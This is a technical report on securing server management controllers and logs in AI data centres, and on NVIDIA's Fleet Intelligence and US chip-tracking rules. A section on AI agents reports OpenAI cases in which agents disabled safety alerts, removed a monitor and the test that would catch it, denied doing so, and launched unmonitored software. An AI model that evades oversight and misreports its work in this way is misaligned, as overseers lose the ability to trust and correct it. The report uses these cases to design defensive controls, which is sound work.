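Reinstalling the operating system, the usual remedy after a break-in, does not remove an intruder from the controller. Upgrading the firmware may not either, because malware can fake the upgrade, as iLOBleed did. The administrator may have to rewrite the controller's memory chip directly or replace the board, which is slow if the intruder might have reached hundreds of servers.

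Security software on the server cannot see what happens inside the controller. According to Farmer, the controller can gain full control of the server's memory, while the server is "both blind and impotent" against it. An intruder could therefore read the server's memory through the controller without the server's security software detecting it.

An intruder can also use one controller to reach others. Data centres often have many identical machines, so a flaw in one controller is probably present in its neighbours. Eclypsium warns that an attacker could order every controller on the same part of the management network to restart its server repeatedly, and that the operator might be unable to stop it. In extreme cases the servers could stay down until someone set each one up again. This is the company's assessment of what the flaws allow, not a report of an actual attack. A training job on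 thousands of accelerators would be an easy target, because losing a few servers is enough to halt it.

If a tenant rents a whole server and takes over its management controller from inside the operating system, that tenant may still control the server after the operator erases the disks and rents it to someone else. Moore notes that companies renting out whole servers turn off one of the internal connections that make this possible.

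The software that operators use to assign servers can reopen a path to the management controller. Ironic, part of the open-source OpenStack project, prepares physical servers for new users. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) reports that a user with permission to install an operating system on a server directly through Ironic could also send arbitrary commands to the server's management controller, and so control the hardware.

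Confidential computing would limit what the first tenant could steal, but the intruder could still falsify the temperatures, power readings and firmware versions that an overseer gets from the controller. The GPU's own signed reports would remain hard to forge.

### Read-only accounts

A read-only account for an outside overseer seems to avoid most of these dangers, but only if the controller's software enforces the account's limits. In 2026, IBM disclosed in *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* that read-only users of its OpenBMC controllers could make themselves administrators. IBM has released firmware that fixes the flaw.

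The permissions manufacturers intend can also be surprising. IPMI has several privilege levels, and Moore looked up the level that each manufacturer's firmware assigns to each command. In 19 of 22 product groups, the firmware assigned the server's serial console to the lowest level an account can have, below the level for reading a temperature. Moore cautions that a controller may enforce stricter rules than its firmware lists. Unless the operator has tested what the controller enforces, an overseer's account may allow much more than reading, both to the overseer and to anyone else who has the password.

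## Access control and logging for management interfaces

Operators cannot rewrite most of this faulty firmware themselves, but they can limit who reaches a controller, restrict what each account may do there, and keep logs that an intruder cannot easily erase.

The official US advice is older than the newest flaws. In June 2023 the National Security Agency and CISA published a joint guide to hardening management controllers. In the announcement from the NSA (2023), Neal Ziring, technical director of its Cybersecurity Directorate, said that organisations frequently overlook defences for these devices. Moore ended the 2026 talk with a newer list of six measures, in order of priority:

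1. Turn off IPMI where the hardware allows it.
2. Turn off the KCS channel, through which the server's operating system can command its own controller without a password.
3. Give every device its own user name and password.
4. Use only Redfish for remote management.
5. Put each device on its own virtual network.
6. Use a dedicated management port.

Moore's list omits firmware updates, although the 2023 guide recommends checking for them monthly or quarterly and NVIDIA urges operators to patch aggressively. This may be because many of the flaws in the talk had no published fix at the time. Moore also ranks the network measures last, but a command from outside reaches them before any of the others.

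### Network isolation

CISA's guidance on *BOD 23-02*, a directive to US federal civilian agencies, rules out direct access to out-of-band interfaces from the public internet. These agencies have 14 days to take an exposed interface off the internet or put a separate access control in front of it. The directive does not bind private companies that rent out GPUs.

The joint guide also recommends limiting which machines inside the organisation can contact the controllers, and Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022) advises allowing only known IP addresses. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, a controller that needs internet access for an update should receive only update traffic, and only during the download.

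Isolating the management network keeps outsiders away from flaws that can be exploited without a password, but it does much less against an intruder who is already on that network. If all 576 servers in NVIDIA's large-cluster design shared one management network, an intruder on one controller could attack the other 575. Moore therefore recommends putting each device on a separate virtual network and blocking traffic between these networks. Standard Ethernet labels allow only 4,094 virtual networks, so a larger site may need switches that let each controller reach the administrators' machines but not other controllers.

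runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* warns that the new flaws may still let intruders bypass network segmentation. A controller is connected to both the management network and its own server, so an intruder who controls it may be able to use it as a bridge between the two.

A dedicated port helps only if the controller does not also use a shared one, so the operator should check that the controller does not respond to requests from the ordinary network.

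But the operator first has to know which controllers it owns. Justin Beals of the compliance company Strike Graph told SC Media that they almost never appear in normal vulnerability scans or equipment lists. Moore's team has released its scanner, OOBscan, as open-source software, so attackers can download it too. It has 116 checks, none of them marked destructive.

### Turning off old interfaces

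Operators who turn off IPMI in the controller's settings should also block it on the network, according to Network World. If the switches block the port that IPMI uses, a settings reset cannot expose IPMI again.

For operators whose old tools still need IPMI, IBM's *IPMI best practices* recommends disabling accounts without names and "cipher 0", an option that lets a client skip authentication. Both problems persist on devices connected to the internet. Of the 40,634 that answered IPMI in Moore's scan, 7,614 accepted a login without a user name and 697 opened a session without a password.

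IBM also recommends a newer cipher suite based on SHA-256, which is sensible but does not remove the password leak. One popular cracking program cannot handle the newer suite on a GPU, but Moore reports that John the Ripper now can.

Turning off IPMI on the network may leave the KCS channel inside the server open. Moore suggests blocking the operating system's drivers for it. This stops ordinary programs from using the channel, but a tenant with full control of the operating system could load the drivers again, so the operator should close the channel on the controller itself. As a compromise, Lenovo's controllers let the operator set how much privilege KCS commands receive. Closing the channel prevents administrators from using it to replace forgotten passwords. It also doesn't protect against Redfish flaws or the hardware links in some ASPEED chips.

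### Passwords, certificates and a gateway

A password's length matters more than its complexity when an attacker can test guesses offline. An eight-character password of 34 possible letters and digits has 34⁸, or about 1.8 trillion, possible values. If Lava's eight-GPU server could try them all in the 32 seconds it needed to crack an HPE factory password, it would take up to 1.8 million years to crack a random 16-character password made from the same symbols.

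Moore also recommends a random user name, because an attacker has to name an account to obtain its password code. Neither precaution helps against a flaw that lets an attacker skip the password check.

Most management controllers do not connect to an organisation's central account system, so when an administrator leaves, someone has to remove that person's account from every controller. One solution is a gateway, a separate computer through which all management commands must pass. Administrators log in to the gateway under their own names, with a password and a second proof such as a hardware key. The gateway stores the controllers' passwords and can change them automatically, so nobody needs to know them.

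CISA wants a separate gateway to check access because a flaw in the controller could defeat the controller's own check. This makes the gateway the most valuable target on the network, since an intruder who takes it over gets every password it holds.

A second authentication factor protects the login but not necessarily the session that follows. Moore found 20,071 devices on the internet whose session identifiers were fixed or predictable. If the controller also accepts unencrypted commands, an attacker who knows the identifier can send a command with the logged-in user's rights. A monitoring program that stays logged in all day is an easy target, which is a good reason to give it as few rights as possible.

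Certificates can replace passwords between the gateway and the controllers. Each controller accepts connections only from clients whose certificates come from an authority it trusts. This works only if the authority's private key stays secret, and Moore notes that AMI shipped such a key inside publicly available firmware. Anyone who extracted it could create certificates, so operators should install their own authority before relying on this method.

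### Separating reading from changing

Most daily work on a controller is reading data from it. A sensible division of permissions would give monitoring programs a read-only account, let technicians restart servers, and let only a few administrators change firmware or accounts.

The roles that manufacturers provide do not always separate permissions this clearly. In IPMI, the Operator level usually lets a user restart a server, choose what it boots from, and clear the event log. A technician who is given this role only to restart servers can therefore also start a different operating system and erase the evidence.

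IPMI's User level is meant for reading sensors, but the firmware on six manufacturers' products also lets accounts at this level run a command that writes to control registers in AMD processors. Among other things, these registers set the processor's power limit and slow down its memory. The operator can check which restrictions a controller enforces by logging in to a spare server with each role and trying commands that the role should not permit. OOBscan can step through every IPMI command for this purpose.

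Administrators sometimes also have a command line on the controller itself. OpenBMC's *Network Security Considerations* cautions that it gives them more privilege than normal operation requires, though they may need it to set up a controller or diagnose a fault. An operator can turn the command line off afterwards.

A gateway can also enforce the separation between read-only access and control, which helps when a controller lets a read-only account gain higher privileges. This is fairly easy with Redfish, because a monitoring gateway could itself log in to the controller and forward only GET requests, which read data.

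A gateway that allows only GET requests can still let attacks through. Moore found a Redfish flaw that let any logged-in user attack the controller's database through the text of a search filter, which a client can put in a GET request. A safer gateway would allow only a fixed list of URLs, such as those for temperature and power, and reject any request that adds to them.

### Approval by two people

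Someone has to be able to install firmware and cut the power, and assigning permissions by role does not protect against that person's mistakes or the theft of their password. The operator can require a second person's approval for the most damaging commands.

Management controllers generally execute a valid command from a single account, so the gateway has to require a second person's approval. Suppose an administrator wants to update the controllers of 40 servers. The request lists the servers, the time window and the SHA-256 hash of the firmware file. A colleague compares the hash with the manufacturer's published value and approves the request. The gateway then sends only that file to those 40 servers. If the approval gave only a version number, an intruder could substitute another file labeled with the same version.

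Power commands need a different rule because restarting one frozen server is routine. A gateway could let each administrator switch off up to eight servers an hour and require another person's approval for more. An intruder with one stolen account would then need 72 hours to shut down a 576-server cluster. However, losing the first few servers could be enough to stop a large training job, so the limit might not protect the job.

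If the cooling fails at night, waiting for a colleague's approval could damage the hardware. Meta's Dimmer lowers power limits in less than a second, which is too fast for human approval. Operators can exempt narrow automatic actions like this one from approval and provide an emergency override that alerts several people whenever someone uses it.

Approval is a useful check only if the approver reads each request, and someone who receives 50 a day may start approving them unread. The requester and approver can also conspire, and a command that enters through a flaw in the controller bypasses the gateway entirely.

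### Signed firmware and protection against old versions

After approval, the controller should check the manufacturer's signature on the new firmware. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards agency NIST, covers this stage for both companies that build servers and those that buy them. The guidelines aim to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and recover securely. They were still the reference standard in March 2026, when Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* explained how they apply to management controllers.

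An old release can have a valid signature and still be unsafe. To block old releases, the manufacturer can put a security number in each one, and the device stores in fuses or protected memory the highest number it has accepted. A device that has accepted number 5 refuses a release with number 4, even if the signature is valid. The manufacturer raises the number only when it fixes a serious flaw, so administrators can still undo an ordinary update that causes problems.

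Firmware recovery can undermine this protection. A server may keep a spare copy of its firmware in case the main one fails. If nobody updates the spare, an intruder could deliberately damage the main copy to make the server return to an old version with a known flaw.

Signature checks can be faulty as well. On one manufacturer's controllers, Moore found only a checksum. A checksum catches accidental damage, but anyone can recompute it for a malicious file. Another manufacturer's controllers read the public key from a file that an intruder could replace. In a third case, the checking code had a flaw that an attacker could exploit with a malformed file.

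NVIDIA advises buyers to ask how a supplier builds, tests and maintains its controller firmware, and to require basic defences such as placing programs at unpredictable memory addresses. These defences make unknown flaws harder to exploit, including flaws in genuine firmware, which a signature check does not address. An operator can hardly add these protections to servers it already owns.

### Handing a server to the next tenant

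A tenant who rents a whole server may leave behind changes to its firmware. Eclypsium demonstrated this in 2019 with a server rented from IBM's cloud. Its researchers added an account to the management controller, made a harmless change to its firmware and returned the server. When they rented the same machine again, the account was gone but the altered firmware was still there.

The server's startup firmware needs the same attention as the controller's. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* described a critical flaw in EDK II, a toolkit that many manufacturers use to build that firmware. Code planted through the flaw would survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk, as it would in the controller. A patch was available but could take months to reach most servers. Nobody was known to have exploited the flaw.

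A careful handover between tenants could go as follows:

1. The operator disconnects the server from the tenant's network and copies its logs elsewhere.
2. It rewrites the firmware of both management controllers, the startup firmware, the accelerators and the network cards, even if their version numbers look right.
3. It replaces the controllers' accounts, certificates and settings with its own standard ones.
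4. It erases the disks and the accelerators' memory.
5. It sends each device a new nonce, and compares the signed measurements and identities with those it recorded before the tenant arrived.

The rewriting should not depend on the controller that the operator is trying to clean, because malware on it can fake an update. Some servers have a separate security chip that can do the rewriting. Without one, a technician may have to connect a programming device to the board. Step 3 may also fail, because a reset did not remove a program that Moore's team had planted through one manufacturer's configuration-restore feature.

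The final check covers only components that produce measurements. The 2023 guide warns that a TPM, a security chip common in servers, does not guarantee that anyone is collecting integrity data from the management controller. It recommends keeping sensitive work on hardware that can audit the firmware of both the controller and the server. Even a perfect handover does not protect neighbouring servers from attacks the tenant made during the rental.

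### AI agents with administrator credentials

Operators already let ordinary software remove and restart faulty servers. An AI agent, in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps, could handle a wider range of faults, but it needs credentials and may interpret its written instructions in ways nobody intended.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its AI agents weakened internal monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. Both cases arose in programming work and did not involve management controllers, so they are indirect evidence about agents that run servers.

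Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that was searching a workplace chat system on 3 October under an instruction not to post messages there. The agent applied that rule to automatic safety alerts as well. A second agent working under it at first objected, then carried out the order and emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one was notified of them.

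In the other case, an agent had a clear instruction never to disable a safety monitor. When it passed the job to a subordinate agent, it softened the requirement to "as appropriate". The agents removed the monitor, along with a test that would have detected the removal. When asked directly, the first agent denied removing anything.

An instruction such as "never turn off logging" is a weak safeguard for an agent that manages servers. The gateway should refuse any command to turn off logging, whatever the agent has concluded about its instructions. The agent's account could be allowed to read sensors and restart one server at a time, but not to change log settings, accounts or firmware.

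An agent that takes orders from the requester is not an independent second approver, because it may raise the right objection and then drop it, as the subordinate agent did. A person should approve firmware updates and mass power-offs. Each agent should also have its own credentials, so that the log shows which agent sent a command and who assigned the work, and those credentials should expire when the agent's task ends.

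OpenAI has since told a separate automated reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It had also seen several cases of an agent launching new software with monitoring turned off. The agent was still monitored, but the new software was not. A server agent could create the same gap by installing an operating system without the usual monitoring program, so the operator should keep a new server out of the cluster until it starts sending monitoring reports.

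OpenAI does not yet know why the agents acted as they did. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thinks the cause may be "benign" over-persistence and is testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The server operator needs the same restrictions whatever the cause.

### What to record

A useful log entry lets an investigator reconstruct a command without relying on anyone's memory, or on an AI agent's account of its own work. For a firmware update, it might contain the following:

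| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 4 December 2026, 02:14:07 UTC |
| Requested by | Administrator 17 |
| Approved by | Administrator 4 |
| Source | Address of administrator 17's computer |
| Target | Server 212, second management controller |
| Command | Install firmware, with `ForceUpdate` on |
| Firmware before | Version and SHA-256 hash |
| Firmware after | Version and SHA-256 hash |
| Result | Success |

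The gateway has to supply the source address, because every command reaches the controller from the gateway's own address and the controller's log cannot distinguish one administrator from another. The firmware hashes are better evidence if they come from signed measurements or a separate security chip than if the controller reports its own. The log should leave out secrets. A Redfish request to change a password contains the new password, so logging the whole request would expose the password to everyone who can read the log.

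The log should also include refused commands, since an account that tries ten forbidden commands in a minute is worth investigating. Requests that only read data can add far more entries. A monitoring program that sends one request a second to each of 576 servers generates almost 50 million entries a day. The operator might delete those after a few weeks and keep the records of changes for years.

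Recording an event is useless if nobody sees the record in time, as happened in OpenAI's first case. NVIDIA suggests watching for changes in firmware, settings and login behaviour. A new administrator account, a changed boot order or a virtual disk attached outside planned maintenance should each alert a person. Someone should occasionally make a harmless change to confirm that the alert arrives.

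### Why the controller's own log is weak

On many products, an intruder needs only Operator rights to clear the controller's event log. An intruder who controls the firmware can also delete single entries or make the controller report a false firmware version, as the iLOBleed rootkit did.

Some attacks, such as guessing IPMI passwords offline, leave no log entries for an attacker to delete. When Moore's team aimed an attack on an iLO 4 controller at the wrong memory address, the controller neither restarted nor logged the fault. An attacker could therefore fail several times before succeeding without the failures appearing in the controller's log.

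Copying each log entry to a separate system as soon as it appears partly protects the log from an intruder who controls the management controller. Redfish lets another computer subscribe to a controller's events and receive them as they happen. The receiving system should add its own time to each entry, because an intruder can change the controller's clock. It also needs different administrators from the servers, or someone with one stolen account could alter both copies.

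An intruder can still stop the copying of logs. The controller should therefore send regular signals even when nothing happens, so that a missing signal triggers an alarm. The last log entries copied before the signals stop may be the most informative, since they could include the login that began the attack.

By comparing the separate logs, the operator can detect commands that bypassed the gateway, which isn't possible with either log alone. For example, if the gateway recorded three commands to a controller on Tuesday and the controller's copied log contains four, someone sent the extra command through an internal path from the server or reached the controller over the network another way.

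The 2023 guide also recommends copying the controller's firmware on a schedule and inspecting it for unexpected changes. This can expose malware that left no log entry, provided the copying tool does not rely on the infected controller for an accurate copy.

### Chaining entries with hashes

The separate system has administrators too, and one of them might alter an old entry. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. The system computes a hash $h_i$ for each entry $e_i$ from the entry and the hash before it:

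$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},e_i)$$

A real log would use a hash function such as SHA-256, but a much simpler one, useless for security, is enough to show the arithmetic. The simple function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The starting hash is 0.

Suppose the log records a GPU's power limit as 700 watts, then 200, then 700 again. An intruder lowered the limit to slow down a training job, then restored it.

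| Entry | Power limit (watts) | Calculation before dividing | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 31 × 0 + 700 = 700 | 700 |
| 2 | 200 | 31 × 700 + 200 = 21,900 | 963 |
| 3 | 700 | 31 × 963 + 700 = 30,553 | 643 |

To hide the attack, the intruder changes entry 2 from 200 to 700. Anyone who recomputes its hash now gets 466, which does not match the stored 963. If the intruder replaces 963 with 466, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose hash should now be 191 instead of 643. The intruder can replace that hash too, which makes the whole altered log consistent.

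The chain therefore protects the log only if someone else holds a copy of a later hash. A person who wrote down 643 before the change would notice that the log now ends in 191. The hash stays short however long the log grows, so sending a copy to another organisation every hour uses almost no bandwidth. The recipient learns nothing useful about the entries from the hash alone.

### Changes that a chain cannot detect

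Entries newer than the last outside copy have no such protection. If the log system sends out its latest hash at 10:00 and an intruder takes control of the system at 10:50, the intruder can rewrite or delete those 50 minutes of entries before the next copy goes out at 11:00. Sending copies more often shortens the period in which entries are unprotected.

A hash chain also preserves false entries. If a compromised controller reports the wrong firmware version, the log will permanently contain that version, with a valid hash. A dishonest operator could keep two chains and show a different one to each inspector. The inspectors would discover this only if they compared hashes.

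Operators also cannot use the hash chain to detect an event that was never recorded. If a tenant shuts down a server through the KCS channel and the controller never reports the command, the log has no entry for it and the hashes remain valid. The operator would have to find the shutdown in another record. For example, readings from the rack's power equipment might show that the server's consumption fell sharply at 02:14, when the log contains no command to turn it off.

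## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the US chip-tracking requirements

A government that suspects an operator of smuggling cannot rely on the operator's own logs. NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, sends information about each server to NVIDIA. The company now wants some foreign customers to use the service to show US officials where their chips are. Congress may soon require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

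### From an optional tool to a condition

In December 2025 NVIDIA presented the service as optional software that operators would install themselves, mainly to find faults and save electricity. The software would read data from the servers but could not change how the GPUs worked.

The cloud companies Lambda and IREN tested the service early, and NVIDIA released it free to everyone in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that by November NVIDIA had begun requiring computing companies in Southeast Asia to enrol to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. Partners get NVIDIA's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips.

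On 30 November NVIDIA extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, for use in BIS audits. NVIDIA will also continue to send people to check customers' sites after delivery.

NVIDIA said the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is not much more than the about 83,000 accelerators whose power Meta managed, according to Ardestani and colleagues. The figure doesn't show how many GPUs are abroad or belong to neoclouds.

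The announcement gives no deadline and does not define "neocloud". TechRadar notes that NVIDIA has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company has not explained how it will verify locations during audits. NVIDIA's obvious sanction would be to stop selling to companies that refuse to comply. This would hurt a neocloud that wants to buy more chips, but not a front company that only planned to resell the ones it had already bought.

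### What the agent collects

An administrator installs the monitoring agent on each server and enrols it with a token, a secret code issued to the customer's account. The server normally appears on NVIDIA's dashboard within five minutes. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent uses less than 500 megabytes of memory and 1 per cent of the processor's time.

According to NVIDIA's *Configuration*, the agent checks the hardware and sends its findings every minute unless the operator changes the settings. It updates the inventory every hour and collects signed evidence from the GPUs every 24 hours. Customers can request an integrity check at any time. The measurements include disk and network use as well as GPU readings. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default storage period of 365 days.

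The agent can also monitor NVIDIA's older Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper GPUs, but attestation still requires Blackwell or Vera Rubin. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, attestation is also limited to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode. A tenant could therefore have strong proof of the identity of a server in that mode while the government's auditor had none from Fleet Intelligence.

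The missing generations matter because smugglers have already moved them. Tom's Hardware reports that the research group C4ADS examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs on Southeast Asian trade routes.

### Where the location comes from

NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* lists what the service can report about each server, including its city, country, latitude and longitude, public network address, serial numbers and the result of its last integrity check. NVIDIA's description does not explain how the service works out the coordinates.

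The report also contains a "compute zone", a label for machines in the same place, which the operator enters when enrolling the agent. NVIDIA's *Inventory* explains that the service now takes the label only from the agent and shows "Unassigned" if there is none. An operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Singapore", so the label is no evidence of location.

The coordinates may be better evidence, since the software reportedly uses signal delays to estimate them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relays a December 2025 Reuters report that compares the precision to that of ordinary internet geolocation. When Tom's Hardware asked, NVIDIA confirmed that the software monitored health, integrity and inventory, but did not formally confirm that it could locate a chip.

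The method greatly affects how easily an operator could cheat. The agent can be set to send its traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer that many data centres use for security. If the service looked up the location of the network address, a proxy in Singapore could make the Shenzhen server appear to be there. If the service instead timed signed answers from the GPU, the proxy could only make the chip look farther away than it is.

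NVIDIA's documentation describes a nonce and a signature, but it does not mention a time limit on the response that is short enough to locate the chip. Without one, a signed response could come from anywhere.

### What an operator could withhold

The agent runs on the operator's server, so the operator can switch it off. One command removes the agent's credentials, and settings can turn off attestation, the inventory or individual measurements. The operator can also make attestation less frequent, as NVIDIA lists a minimum interval of five minutes but no maximum.

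These settings have ordinary uses, such as retiring a machine or limiting what a supplier learns. They also leave traces, because the service records its last contact with each agent. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, an optional feature removes machines from the dashboard after a long period without contact, but machines removed this way or by hand remain in the inventory report with the date of removal.

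An auditor could therefore ask about, say, 40 servers that stopped reporting in March, if the record still exists. The customer can change how long the service keeps data, so an auditor who comes once a year should insist on a retention period of at least a year.

An operator who never enrols a server does not leave even this trace, so the auditor would need sales records or export papers to notice the omission.

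### What an operator could falsify

NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code so that customers can confirm that it collects only data about the machine. A dishonest operator could also take the code and alter it. The enrolment token identifies the customer's account but doesn't prove which program produced the data, so an operator could probably use an altered agent to send invented temperatures, utilisation figures and serial numbers.

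Attestation prevents some of these tricks but not others:

| Operator's action | Blackwell and Vera Rubin, with attestation | Hopper and older |
|---|---|---|
| Invents temperature or utilisation readings | Could go unnoticed | Could go unnoticed |
| Lists a GPU that does not exist | No valid signature | Could go unnoticed |
| Installs altered GPU firmware | Measurements should not match | Could go unnoticed |
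| Enters a false compute zone | Could go unnoticed | Could go unnoticed |
| Moves a GPU abroad and relays its signed answers | Passes unless someone times the answers | No signed answer needed |

Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia buys 600 B200s and 400 H100s, then secretly resells 100 of each. It could alter its agents to keep reporting all 400 H100s, with believable temperatures. The altered agents could not produce signed answers for the missing B200s unless the new owners kept those chips connected and answered a new nonce every day. Some new owners might agree, but this would tie them to the neocloud and leave network traffic that investigators could look for.

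An honest operator's records can also look suspicious. Before version 1.3, a bug made GB200 GPUs appear with duplicate serial numbers, as they would if someone had copied one chip's record to hide a gap. Another bug, fixed in version 1.4, stopped the agent from sending a server's first inventory if the driver could not see one of its GPUs. Auditors should compare the identities in the signed evidence before accusing anyone.

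Auditors should also check the details behind the summary status. In NVIDIA's sample inventory record, the integrity status is "Verified", although the details below it show a nonce mismatch and an overall result of false. The record is made up and the contradiction is probably an oversight, but an auditor who copied only the status column from a real report with the same contradiction would miss the failure.

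### Signed reports

An operator who downloads an ordinary inventory table can edit it before giving it to an auditor. Fleet Intelligence therefore offers a signed version, which NVIDIA's *Reports* recommends for audits and regulatory compliance. NVIDIA's signature covers every row of the table and the time the service generated it. Anyone with NVIDIA's public key can check the signature using cosign, a free program. If the operator deletes a row or changes a city, the check fails.

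But if an altered agent had already sent a false serial number, NVIDIA's service would sign the false number too.

The operator can also filter the report by compute zone, group or tag before downloading it. A report covering only the company's one well-run data centre would still have a valid signature. BIS could avoid this problem by choosing the filters itself or getting the complete report directly from NVIDIA.

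Sites without a network connection can run the agent offline and save its findings to files. This is useful for maintenance, but the files don't pass through the service that signs reports, so an auditor would have no easy way to tell whether someone had edited them.

### New risks for the operator

Fleet Intelligence needs much less access than a remote administrator does. The agent sends data outward and does not change the server's settings. By default, only programs on the same server with the right permissions can query it. An administrator can let other monitoring tools query it over the network, but that connection is unencrypted. NVIDIA's example for one common installation method makes the agent listen on all of the server's network addresses, which could expose it to the internet if one of them is public and there is no firewall.

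The data that NVIDIA's service collects is also a target for attackers. The service stores server names, internal addresses and firmware versions, and it checks each machine against a database of known security flaws. The results help operators decide what to repair first, but an intruder in a customer's account might also learn from them which machines are easiest to attack. Customers can restrict each key to one of three access levels, which limits the damage if a key is stolen.

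An out-of-band collector, also listed in the release notes, reports the health of firmware on GPU baseboards. Such a collector would normally need an account on the management controller. Some controllers enforce read-only accounts poorly, so operators should protect that account's password more carefully than the enrolment token.

Some neoclouds may worry more about NVIDIA itself. NVIDIA runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service, so these customers would be showing a supplier and possible competitor how busy their machines are. Operators can change the settings to stop sending performance measurements but keep sending inventory and attestation data, which is nearly all a location audit needs. The November announcement does not specify whether neoclouds may do this under the new requirement.

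### The November export rule

NVIDIA announced its requirement 11 days after the new BIS rule on remote access took effect. Martin reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Monitoring could help a company get such a licence by showing that chips it bought earlier are still in place.

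Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers win approval. The company is an American NVIDIA partner with its Asian hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin supported extra safeguards but feared that the rules would vilify "an entire region" and slow down customers who had already passed background checks.

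Fleet Intelligence offers little help with the rule's main aim of stopping Chinese companies from using restricted chips through foreign data centres. A GPU's readings do not show who is renting it, so BIS would need the operator's customer records.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require a "chip security mechanism" for each covered chip sent to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has diverted the chip to a country of concern (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

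The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and one of the listed options is a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists other options, including location signals and company attestations (formal statements by a company, not digital signatures from a chip). The Commerce Department would choose among the options and would need only one, so it could carry out the act through inspections and paperwork, without timing signals to locate chips.

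The March text also requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. Fleet Intelligence could qualify as a software mechanism, but the department would have to decide whether software that an operator can alter is reliable enough. It could reasonably decide differently for H100s and B200s.

The committee's version gave the government more time than the original bill of May 2025. The last column of this table assumes that the act becomes law at the end of December 2026 with the March deadlines:

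| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| Issue a rule on reporting failures and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | End of 2030 |

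Rehman thinks these periods are far too long and wants the department to finish early, which the text would allow.

The reporting rule may prove as important as the mechanism. BIS would have to receive a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when there were signs of tampering. A chip's failure to respond would therefore need an explanation, even without evidence of smuggling.

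Ordinary faults would often stop chips from reporting. At the failure rate in Lablup's cluster, 100,000 GPUs would have about 60 failures a day. If every failure interrupted the tracking and required an immediate report, BIS would receive about 60 reports a day about faults such as broken network cards. The March text allows a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. A week would probably remove most false alarms, but it would also give a smuggler a week before anyone had to report the interruption.

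The act would also let the department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory. The argument is strong, because auditors could use the record to find chips that nobody had enrolled.

### The dispute over feasibility

The act's supporters point to smuggling cases. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited criminal charges over an alleged scheme to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. The select committee had also concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted NVIDIA chips to develop its model. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants every chip that leaves the US to carry a tag showing where it goes.

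CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the research organisation Center for AI Safety, also supports the act and considers location checks accurate enough to be useful.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, who had earlier proposed a boot lock for exported chips, says NVIDIA was more confident in private. According to Newsroom America, Foster told *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November that NVIDIA's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not answer the magazine's request for confirmation.

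Foster is a cosponsor of the act, so this second-hand account would be weak evidence by itself. NVIDIA's announcement 18 days later makes it more believable, because the company could hardly claim that verifying locations is impossible while telling customers to use its software to do it.

But the trade association may be partly right. NVIDIA can probably estimate the location of an honest customer's server, and inspectors can visit it. Detecting a smuggler who alters the agent, uses a proxy and relays signed answers is much harder. NVIDIA's announcement includes no results from tests against such a smuggler.

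### Predictable inspections

The Commerce Department could avoid most of these technical problems by choosing site visits, but smugglers could prepare for the visits. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal experience, objects that the March text calls for "periodic" audits and doesn't require surprise ones. A company that knows the date can remove incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones.

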